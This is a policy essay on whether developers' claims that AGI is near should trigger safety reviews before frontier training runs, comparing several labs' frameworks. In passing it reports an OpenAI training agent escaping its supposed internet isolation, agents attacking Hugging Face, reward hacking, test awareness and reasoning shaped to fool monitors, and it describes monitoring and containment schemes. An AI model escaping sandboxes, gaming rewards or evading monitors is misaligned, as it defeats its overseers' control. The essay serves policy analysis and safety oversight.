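# Should a developer's claim that AGI is near trigger a safety review before each frontier training run?

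## The question and the terms it needs

A pre-run review is a safety review that an AI developer completes before it starts a training run or lets one continue. In a pre-deployment review, the developer tests a trained model before using it or selling access to it. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and AI companies have argued about how early reviews should happen and what should make them obligatory. Some companies say publicly that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work) is close. One view is that when a developer says this, everyone else has a reason to want its next large run checked before it begins.

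On 1 December 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, told an Amazon conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). If OpenAI has yet to start training one of those models, must anyone review the plan first? If so, is Altman's remark the reason, or would the same review be due if he had said nothing?

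### The life of a frontier model

A frontier training run is meant to produce a model at least as capable as any that exists. It comes in the middle of a longer series of steps, and a review could take place between almost any two of them.

| Stage | What happens | Where a review could sit |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The developer settles the data, the amount of computation, the dates and the computing cluster | At the end of planning, before any training |
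| Pretraining | The model learns to predict text and other data; this is usually the largest stage | At points fixed in advance along the way |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) training | The model acts, earns a score, and the training process adjusts it towards higher scores | Before the stage starts, and again before it continues |
| Testing of checkpoints | Testers examine saved copies of the model partway through either kind of training | In the decision to go on, pause or change the run |
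| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff and systems use the model | Before the first internal use |
| Release | Customers or the public get access | Before release |

Changing a training run costs least while it is still being planned. Altman has said that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in early 2023, cost more than $100 million to train, a figure repeated in ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI" with its next frontier AI model*.

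RL training has changed since the debate began. Slides from October 2023 on the website of the US Department of Energy (2023) put it under "post-training", the phase in which a developer makes targeted changes to align a model with human preferences. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes a more ambitious use in *An Alien Mind*. He writes that in mid-2023 a project called RLSlow produced the first results that gave his team confidence it could scale up the training of reasoning models, in which a pretrained model learns to form its own chains of thought. Three years later, such models can operate computers. A model that practises such work during training can do damage before anyone has decided to deploy it, so much of the argument in 2026 concerns RL runs, whereas in 2023 it concerned the size of the next model.

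The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), an explicitly non-binding list of practices for companies, suggested testing earlier or comparable models before training a new one, to learn how dangerous abilities grow with size. Developers would then test the new model at checkpoints chosen beforehand, and could pause or adjust the run based on the results. They would test it more heavily before release, then keep testing it at regular intervals afterwards. The document recommended starting this early because a dangerous model can cause harm without being released, if someone steals or leaks it.

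Companies divide AI development into stages differently. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides it into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. Training is part of research, so the review at the end of that stage examines a model that already exists. Whether anyone must also review a training run before it starts is a separate question.

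### What a review can examine

"Safety review" can mean an inspection of the planned run, the training environment, or the finished model. The available evidence is quite different for each, and people who disagree about pre-run review sometimes have different inspections in mind.

Reviewers of a planned run have no model to test, so they work from the amount of computation, the data, the security arrangements, the abilities the developer expects, and the behaviour of older models. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, points out that companies plan such expensive runs in detail and so already hold the relevant documents. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) argues that a run's length, computation, quantity of data and expected ability should be in some proportion to one another, so an outsider can compare the figures and ask about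 any mismatch.

The training environment consists of the sandboxes (isolated computing spaces), network restrictions and monitoring that surround the model. A developer can change it without changing the model. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that OpenAI did so in October 2026, when it resumed training its most capable models after a pause but cut off their internet access. An agent in training had earlier reached an outside chatbot from a setting that OpenAI believed was cut off from the internet. OpenAI had kept a few connections open for purposes such as logging, and the AI agents it assigned to attack them found weaknesses in almost every one. Reviewers can run such attacks before the new model exists, but only with the models they already have, which may be weaker than the one the environment must later contain.

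A finished model provides the best evidence because testers can observe its behavior, but testing at that stage is too late to prevent problems during training. Testing checkpoints is a middle option, since testers have a real model but not the final one.

### What can set a review off

The trigger is the event or measurement that makes a review obligatory, and the proposals fall into three kinds.

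A statement trigger requires a safety review if the developer's executives announce that AGI is near or that a coming model brings it closer.

A measurement trigger depends on a number or a test result. Most published company policies work this way. In December 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, compared twelve of them and found that nine contained capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability, for example in cyberattack, at which extra safeguards are required (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). OpenAI has since argued, in an essay covered by The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing successive thresholds. It named perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), as the most promising basis for these thresholds,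 alongside other evaluations.

A fixed rule covers every run in some class, regardless of what anyone has said or measured. For example, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run.

These kinds differ in when they can take effect. A capability test needs a model to test, so it can interrupt a run or apply to the next one, but it cannot come before the run that first crosses the capability threshold unless the developer extrapolates from an older model. Computation is the one measurement available before a run, because the developer knows roughly how much it intends to use. Regulators have often used compute thresholds, amounts of training computation counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), to decide when extra scrutiny begins. A fixed rule also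 has to define which runs count as "frontier", and computation is the obvious way to do that, so in practice a compute threshold and a fixed rule can be nearly the same.

### Two texts from early 2023

The present debate goes back to *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post OpenAI published in February 2023 about how it meant to approach AGI. OpenAI considered independent audits before release important already, and promised to say more about them within the year. It expected that review before training might matter later, without specifying when: "it may be important to get independent review before starting to train future systems". It also suggested that the most advanced developers might one day agree to limit how fast they increased the computation used for new models. Finally, it called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run, and for governments to have insight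 into runs above a certain scale.

Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI wrote that it was becoming more cautious about creating models, as well as deploying them, as its systems came closer to AGI. This is the closest the post comes to a timeline trigger, but it leaves OpenAI to judge how near AGI is and how much caution is enough.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* criticized the missing date by asking readers to imagine ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want, in the most responsible way possible, once climate change starts to be a real threat. The comparison is unkind, but it identifies a weakness. A promise to accept review "at some point" binds nobody until someone other than the promiser can say that the point has come. OpenAI left the same gap in its principles of April 2026. As quoted by Euronews (2026), it foresees working with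 governments and other AGI projects to "sufficiently solve serious alignment, safety or societal problems before proceeding further", but what counts as sufficient remains open.

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter quoted OpenAI's remark about when independent review might be needed and replied, "We agree. That point is now." It has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

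The institute demanded much more than the review OpenAI had spoken of in the passage it quoted. Its letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside experts would audit compliance. Review of individual runs would have come later, under those protocols. A reader can accept that the time for review had come in March 2023 and still reject the pause, and the two demands have had separate supporters ever since.

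The Future of Life Institute based its case on a race between laboratories and on systems that were becoming competitive with people at general tasks, not on any company's forecast. When critics objected that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the institute answered in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that total training computation was a good proxy and that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. So the best-known early demand to act before training started from OpenAI's words but relied on a fixed rule, with computation as the boundary.

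### Why AGI is hard to write down as a trigger

A claim about AGI can create a duty only if AGI is defined clearly enough for an outsider to tell whether a developer has made the claim. The definitions in use differ. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's 2023 post uses "generally smarter than humans", which drops both the autonomy and the reference to paid work. The Future of Life Institute describes systems "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task". This is a much higher bar, because a system could outperform ordinary workers in most jobs and still lose to the best people at many tasks.

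Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels of AGI instead of a single threshold: "emerging", "competent", "expert", "virtuoso" and "superhuman". OpenAI has its own scale with different levels. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI executives placed the company on the lowest level, close to the second, which is for systems that solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools. The DeepMind researchers held that no system had got past "emerging". Levels make vague claims more precise, but a regulator would still have to choose which level triggers a review, and the developer would still be the one reporting which level it had reached.

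The one serious attempt to use AGI as a legal term went badly. OpenAI and Microsoft wrote it into their commercial agreement, so the contract depended on knowing when AGI had arrived, as the programmer Simon Willison observed. According to the blog TechTrenches, relaying a report from The Information, the test in the 2023 contract was whether systems could generate at least $100 billion in profit. If that report is right, two well-advised companies with a great deal of money at stake found no better test than profit. A profit test would be useless for safety purposes, because profits on that scale would come long after the training run. In April 2026, the companies amended the deal so that OpenAI could no longer use AGI to get out of its revenue-sharing payments.

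Five months later OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term no longer served as a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) reproduces these remarks from The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Whether or not that is right, Brockman's words sound like a claim that AGI has arrived, yet he stopped short of making one, so a lawyer could argue either side. OpenAI has also said that it expects AGI to come through steady improvement and no longer looks for a sudden breakthrough, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. If so, there may be no particular day on which a review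 should be triggered.

Timeline statements, the public claims that AGI will arrive by some date or that a given model brings it closer, raise a further problem, because the label covers two quite different things. Some are calendar forecasts. OpenAI set itself the goal of an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, as The Decoder reported. A forecast like that names no run. If it triggers a review at all, it triggers one for every large run between now and the date, and the statement has then turned into a fixed rule that happens to have a speech at the front of it. (How accurate such forecasts are is a separate question.)

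Other statements concern one model or one run, so a reviewer at least knows where to look. Altman made both kinds in the same conversation on 1 December. He said that by the end of 2027 what people expect AI to do would have "totally changed", and that the next class of models would be the smartest thing known. But claims about a single model often come too late or give too little detail. Brockman spoke about Astra at its launch, when his claim could have triggered a review only of whatever OpenAI trained next. And when OpenAI described an earlier frontier model as a step on its "path to AGI" before releasing it, ITPro noted that the company gave no details of what the model might do.

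## What developers have promised to check before training and before release

In May 2024, at a government summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy that links stated levels of dangerous ability to safeguards and decisions. Four more companies joined later. METR counted twelve published policies in March 2025 and again in December, so by its count eight of the twenty companies had not published one.

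Signatories must assess a model's risks before deploying it. The words "as appropriate" let each signatory decide whether to do so before a given training run as well. Signatories made a firmer promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits set in their own frameworks. That promise gives a company a reason to abandon a run, but it sets no deadline for checking whether the risks exceed those limits.

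The earliest frameworks had a similar gap. In an early comparison of three of them, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, METR found that all three set conditions for halting development as well as deployment. The companies typically planned tests during training, before deployment and after deployment, but this schedule did not include checking the plan for a training run before it began.

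### OpenAI's thresholds, 2023 to May 2026

In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI said it would test for dangerous abilities at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective compute counts gains from better algorithms as well as raw computation. A run with ten times the previous model's effective compute would pass three such points, at two, four and eight times that model's level. At each one, OpenAI would fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks, because an ordinary test can miss abilities that a determined user could draw out. It would then score the model with and without safeguards.

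OpenAI promised not to release a model that scored above "medium" after safeguards, or to keep developing one that scored above "high". The summary's author liked having decisions fixed in advance but wanted lower thresholds. OpenAI's board formally had the final say and could overrule Sam Altman if it thought the risks were too high, as SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) reported.

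OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 around two capability levels, High and Critical. Roughly, a model at High could make known routes to severe harm much easier, and a model at Critical could open up new ones. Under the framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

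So a High result can delay a launch while training continues, and only a Critical result affects training. That duty starts when the model reaches the Critical level, which may be halfway through a run. OpenAI could use the framework to decide whether to continue a run, but the framework has no step for deciding whether to start one.

Before OpenAI decides whether to deploy a model, its staff write a Capabilities Report on whether the model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews both reports and judges how much risk is left. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group then advises OpenAI's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can accept or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security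 Committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI also reserved the right to change the requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must stay at a more protective level. Even with these conditions, the same test result can have different consequences depending on what a competitor has released.

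According to Goryachev (2026), a personal blog relaying a Financial Times report, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had done much of this testing, and divided the biological and cyber evaluations among senior staff in separate teams. If that is right, the duties in the framework still stand, but no single team is responsible for carrying out the tests.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained "the foundation". The *Frontier Governance Framework* distinguishes what OpenAI will do before release from what it might do earlier. Risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development, but models "undergo" a set of evaluations before deployment. If too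 much risk remains, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added enough protection. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve the model for continued development and internal use as well as for release.

The document covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally, where the concern is that a model might evade oversight. For the most part, it therefore does not cover models that are still in training and not yet in use.

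OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompting may bring out more. It has also sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. This second practice means a safeguard can take effect before anyone has proved the danger.

The framework sorts models into three tiers of ability in each of several areas of risk. In cyber offense, for example, a top-tier model could find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks without human help. In loss of control, a top-tier model outperforms "the world's leading experts across diverse, open-ended, complex projects" and can escape detection while doing so. That is at least as demanding as most definitions of AGI. OpenAI's safety policy thus includes something very like AGI as a level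 for evaluators to look for, though OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. A statement by Altman that the level is near does not trigger any action under the framework.

### OpenAI's rules for the training run itself

OpenAI's duties during training became much more specific in August 2026. In July its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and by August early evidence suggested that its upcoming model Astra might have Critical cyberattack capability. OpenAI paused some RL training while it strengthened its research environments. It also admitted that its existing policy was too narrow and concluded that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

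Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how the new monitoring works. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. When they detect something suspicious, automated investigators check the model's actions, any available reasoning and the order of events for signs of problems such as unauthorized access or data theft. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false positive, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot.

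This rule covers all RL training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical cyber abilities and extended the rule to all of Astra's tool use. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system adds 20% to the computation used to run the models it monitors. If both half-hour limits are fully used, about an hour could pass between a concern and a pause. But once a model is covered, its own conduct triggers the review, so nobody has to predict anything or wait for a formal capability test.

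On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough) for frontier reinforcement learning runs, which added a duty that applies earlier in the process. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) gives the fullest account of the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Bu interprets the requirement as covering both starting and continuing a run.

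The training team first writes its case. Someone from another team then writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team has to answer this report. The case then goes to the head or vice president of research, the head of safety, and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run.

The case has to deal with three layers of protection: alignment training, containment and monitoring.

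Alignment training is meant to make bad conduct less likely. Much of the work is checking the training tasks, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well. If a task has a loophole, a model can learn to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking. Under OpenAI's guidelines, AI agents find and repair such tasks, and people also review the datasets. According to the Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, developers should also track whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, and set the levels of such recognition that block progress. The automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If they did, training could teach a model to produce reasoning that looks harmless, and the people monitoring it would lose a source of evidence.

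OpenAI wants its engineers to test containment by repeatedly attacking the sandboxes with checkpoints from frontier runs, after analyzing the safety of doing so. A checkpoint from the current run is a more realistic attacker than an older model. But no such checkpoint exists on the first day, so the method is better suited to a review of whether a run may continue than to one of whether it may start.

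The monitoring should catch nearly every known kind of misconduct, even if that means some false alarms. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically. Developers should keep tamper-proof records of what agents did so that investigators can rely on them.

The reviewers' approval can also lapse. If a new security hole may undermine a safety case, OpenAI should have a plan ready to pause every affected run. Developers should also be able to trace where a misaligned model's outputs have gone, such as into training data or the grading of other models, and undo the effects if necessary, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome). After a serious incident, OpenAI is supposed to investigate how the behavior arose in training, notify affected outsiders, and publish its findings.

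The research executives responsible for a run answer for its safety case, and for any incident, in their performance reviews. A research head also holds one of the three vetoes, so someone who badly wants the run may be both its sponsor and one of its judges. Either of the other two vetoes can stop the run on its own, which limits the damage, but all three belong to senior managers at the same company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz argues for extending the veto to the board and to members of the technical staff. He also wants OpenAI to count a model's attempted misconduct as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it. He thinks the full list would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice but would still fall short of a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

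The guidelines cover only RL training, not pretraining or internal or external deployment, so they are narrower than some headlines suggested. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices. Bu reports that OpenAI was putting the recommendations in place internally and expected to revise them over the following weeks. In late September, the guidelines were a detailed statement of intent that the company had partly acted on.

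Seven weeks later OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. Its post of 18 November describes the reviews between research, internal deployment and external deployment, and explains why the evidence changes from one stage to the next. During training OpenAI is least sure that a model is aligned, so it relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the system around it.

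OpenAI also checks, during training and again before deployment, how monitorable a model is, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe conduct from its reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat before cheating is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. Determinations about these protections "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and the board's committee has an oversight role. The advisory group's part is looser here than in the 2025 procedure for release, where it reviews both reports and makes a recommendation.

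Outsiders have begun to see some of this material. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations that study or test AI systems: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that their first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Depending on the assessment, they can examine checkpoints, training data, source code and monitoring systems. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. The assessors add outside evidence to the safety cases, but OpenAI's executives hold the vetoes in the September guidelines.

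OpenAI wants its rivals to accept similar checks. It has proposed shared capability thresholds, and the first check would concern monitorability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, notes that OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass. The proposal creates no duty for anyone until other companies agree on those points.

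### Anthropic's move from a pause to a report

Anthropic began with a stricter promise than OpenAI's. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out AI Safety Levels, modelled on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous organisms. Each level required security and deployment safeguards. Anthropic promised to test its models during training every time effective compute grew fourfold, and every three months. If a model was about to need stronger safeguards than Anthropic had ready, the company would pause training until those safeguards were in place.

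The pledge mattered because it linked a test to a consequence. Anthropic also intended its tests to give warning before a model reached the dangerous level, so that the pause would come in time. Strictly speaking, this was still a check during a run, but a company that has promised to stop partway through has good reason to ask, before it spends the money, whether it will be allowed to finish.

By 2025 Anthropic had also required itself to develop an "affirmative case" for much more capable models. This would identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the requirement. High-risk cases would go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors.

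Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the old pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is that if one careful company stops alone, less careful ones take the lead and the world may end up no safer. But this exception weakens the rule most in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners.

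In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out its plans for safeguards, which it may change but will try not to make less ambitious. A Risk Report, published every three to six months, brings together threat models, evidence, safeguards and a review of past decisions. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists these among the most important parts, along with chances for the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust to veto big advances in capability. Anthropic also says it will work towards comprehensive public review of the reports by outsiders.

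Under the first policy, growth in computation during a run triggered a review, with a quarterly backstop. Risk Reports instead follow the calendar, so a large run can start, and perhaps finish, between reports. The advantage of a periodic report over a review of a single run is that it can cover everything the company is doing, including older models already in use internally.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's new policy as a plan of action that commits the company to nothing, since Anthropic can change it at any time. He thinks it will have some influence on what the company does, but outsiders have to trust Anthropic's judgement. He is also troubled that Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do. If safety across the industry requires the second list, a company that does only the first is doing too little by its own account.

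Later in 2026 Nathan Calvin, who works for the AI policy group Encode, publicly made a similar complaint that version 3 abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it cannot provide enough assurance about risk. He also objected to Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", which he says has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model. Both men can be right, because Anthropic has held back when it judged this wise but has given up a rule that would have required it to do so.

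### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024 and revised several times since, is built around "critical capability levels". At each level, a model could do severe harm in some area, such as cyberattacks, unless Google adds protection. Evaluators set alert thresholds below these levels so that tests give warning before a model reaches them. In the first version, the company aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning.

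When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind staff write a response plan, which several internal bodies may have to review and approve. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes the wording in force in 2025, which names the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and the Trust & Compliance Council. A model that has reached a critical level for misuse can be released only if the appropriate body also finds its safety case adequate. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended such reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research, reasoning that such a model can be dangerous before any customer has it.

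Alert thresholds move the review earlier, but no earlier than when a model reaches one. If last year's model came close to an alert threshold, a cautious council could ask for a plan before approving the next run, but there is no public sign of a rule requiring it to. The company's council has AGI in its name, but its review of a model is triggered by a test result in a particular area of risk.

### Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI

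There is no evidence that Meta, xAI or Zhipu AI has a fixed duty to pass a safety review before a large training run. The three companies differ in what they have promised for later stages.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, requires the company to stop developing a model if it finds that the model would uniquely enable one of the catastrophic outcomes on the framework's list. Meta then rates the risk "critical" and restricts access to a small number of experts while it looks for ways to reduce the danger. If the risk is one level lower, "high", Meta does not release the model. A pause therefore depends on whether the model would make a particular disaster possible, such as the spread of a biological weapon, rather than on its score on a general scale. This leaves the company considerable room for argument, because somebody has to conclude that the model would "uniquely"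 enable the outcome.

xAI, the developer of Grok, put numbers in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It aimed to deploy only systems that answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions, for instance about biological weapons, and that lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Anyone with access to the same questions can check figures like these. But both of them describe a finished system, and neither tells xAI's engineers anything about whether to start the next run.

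Zhipu AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve developers' policies did not include Zhipu or any other Chinese company. Zhipu's clearest public promise about training is therefore the Seoul wording, which calls for a review "as appropriate", and the company has no framework of its own that defines when a review is appropriate.

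### Forecasts and the reviews that exist

The triggers for review in these policies are test results, growth in computation, scheduled dates, alerts during training, and moves from one stage of development to the next. None of the policies requires a review because an executive announces that AGI will arrive next year or that the next model will be the smartest thing in existence.

OpenAI has come closest to acting on its expectations about future models. In August 2026 it justified going beyond its existing framework partly by "the signals we are seeing from upcoming model progress". In September it introduced the idea of compulsory safety documentation by saying that "we are entering a new era". In both cases, OpenAI's beliefs about where its models were heading led it to adopt stricter rules. But the rules do not refer to those beliefs, so the September guidelines apply to a frontier RL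 run regardless of what Altman has said about it.

The table lists each developer's latest arrangements described above. OpenAI's entry includes the September guidelines, which the company was still putting in place when it published them.

| Developer | Duty before a run | Duty during a run | Duty before release | Trigger | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Written safety case for frontier RL runs; none found for pretraining | Monitor tool use; pause on unresolved alerts; safeguards if a model reaches Critical | Safety review before internal use and again before external release | Any frontier RL run; an alert; a capability threshold; a change of stage | Head or vice president of research, head of safety or chief scientist for RL runs; leadership for release, with board oversight |
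| Anthropic | No fixed duty found | Risk Reports every three to six months, not tied to a run; the early pledge to pause has gone | Safeguards according to the model's abilities | The calendar; a big advance in capability | Chief science officer, chief executive, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Google DeepMind | No fixed duty found | Response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold | Adequate safety case for a model at a critical level; also for some large-scale internal use | A test result | Internal safety and compliance councils |
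| Meta | No fixed duty found | Stop development if the risk is "critical" | No release while the risk is "high" | A finding that the model would enable a listed catastrophe | Meta's leadership |
| xAI | No fixed duty found | No fixed duty found | Meet numerical limits on harmful answers and dishonesty | A benchmark score | Unclear |
| Zhipu AI | Seoul wording only: assess "as appropriate" | Seoul wording only: assess "as appropriate" | Assess risks, under the Seoul commitments | The company's own judgement | Unclear |

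## The case for a review before every frontier run

Some people want a law that makes every leading developer assess the risks of a frontier training run before it begins, whatever earlier tests have shown. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has come closest to outlining one. Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk assessments if outsiders audit them, and OpenAI accepts a narrower version of the idea in its guidelines for RL runs. The four main arguments for the position are independent of each other, and only the argument from consistency requires a company to have said anything about AGI.

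### Consistency

A company that says AGI is near often also says that AGI could be dangerous. If it believes both, and if its next large run is one of the few that could lead to AGI, it should examine that run closely before starting it. If it treats the run as routine, it either doubts what it has told investors and the public or is reckless by its own standards.

Amodei has supplied most of these premises himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that building AI too fast is reckless, and that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer. On 30 November he wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor without human involvement, which he calls "full" recursive self-improvement, but may be able to in the near future. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) quotes the passage in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to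 pace the frontier*. In it, Amodei says it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to do this. Anthropic had by then postponed pretraining its next model, so it had acted on these views at least once.

Google looks less consistent. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google then released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. It may have reviewed the training runs privately, but it has published no rule requiring such reviews.

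Critics have used the same argument against Amodei. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, said that if Amodei really thinks frontier AI could end humanity, he has no business running Anthropic. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, contrasted Amodei's essays with the company's lobbying and complained that Anthropic has promoted only one federal bill. The October draft of that bill would have let the government block dangerous models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Anthropic has also given investors a different message from the one in Amodei's essays. Freedom Bunker notes that the company's share prospectus described a continuous, overlapping series of releases as essential to staying at the frontier.

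But a company can avoid the charge of inconsistency by keeping quiet. If two companies plan identical runs and only one has told investors that its run may produce AGI, the argument applies only to that company, although the runs are equally dangerous. The argument also shows only what a company should do by its own standards, not that a government may force it to act. To justify force, a government needs a reason to think the run is dangerous, and the company's statement helps only if it is evidence of danger.

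### Stakes

If a training run has a small chance of producing a system that could do enormous harm, waiting a few weeks for a review can be worthwhile even if most runs turn out to be harmless. This argument assumes that the chance of disaster is more than negligible, that the review would reduce it, and that the delay would do little harm by comparison.

The second premise is that the risk can be changed. If each new model carried a fixed risk, checking the plan would achieve nothing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explicitly rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and says that choices made by developers and governments change the size of the risk. He had made a related claim in September, which Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* reports in Romanian. He thought that if slowing down gave developers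 even one or two more years before models reached critical levels of ability, and they used the time to advance alignment, they could considerably reduce the risk of something going badly wrong. Developers have to use the time, because a review that delays a run while nobody fixes anything only postpones the danger.

The world as a whole would lose little by waiting six weeks for a better model, but a company that waited alone could lose first place. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei puts the American companies' lead over Chinese developers at six to twelve months at most, so six weeks would use up between a ninth and a quarter of it.

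This is a reason to want a law. If every American developer had to wait, none would lose ground to another, although Chinese developers would still gain on all of them. Amodei would address that by also restricting China's access to advanced chips.

Share prices are little help in measuring the cost of a delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. But the company had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month in its prospectus in late October, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

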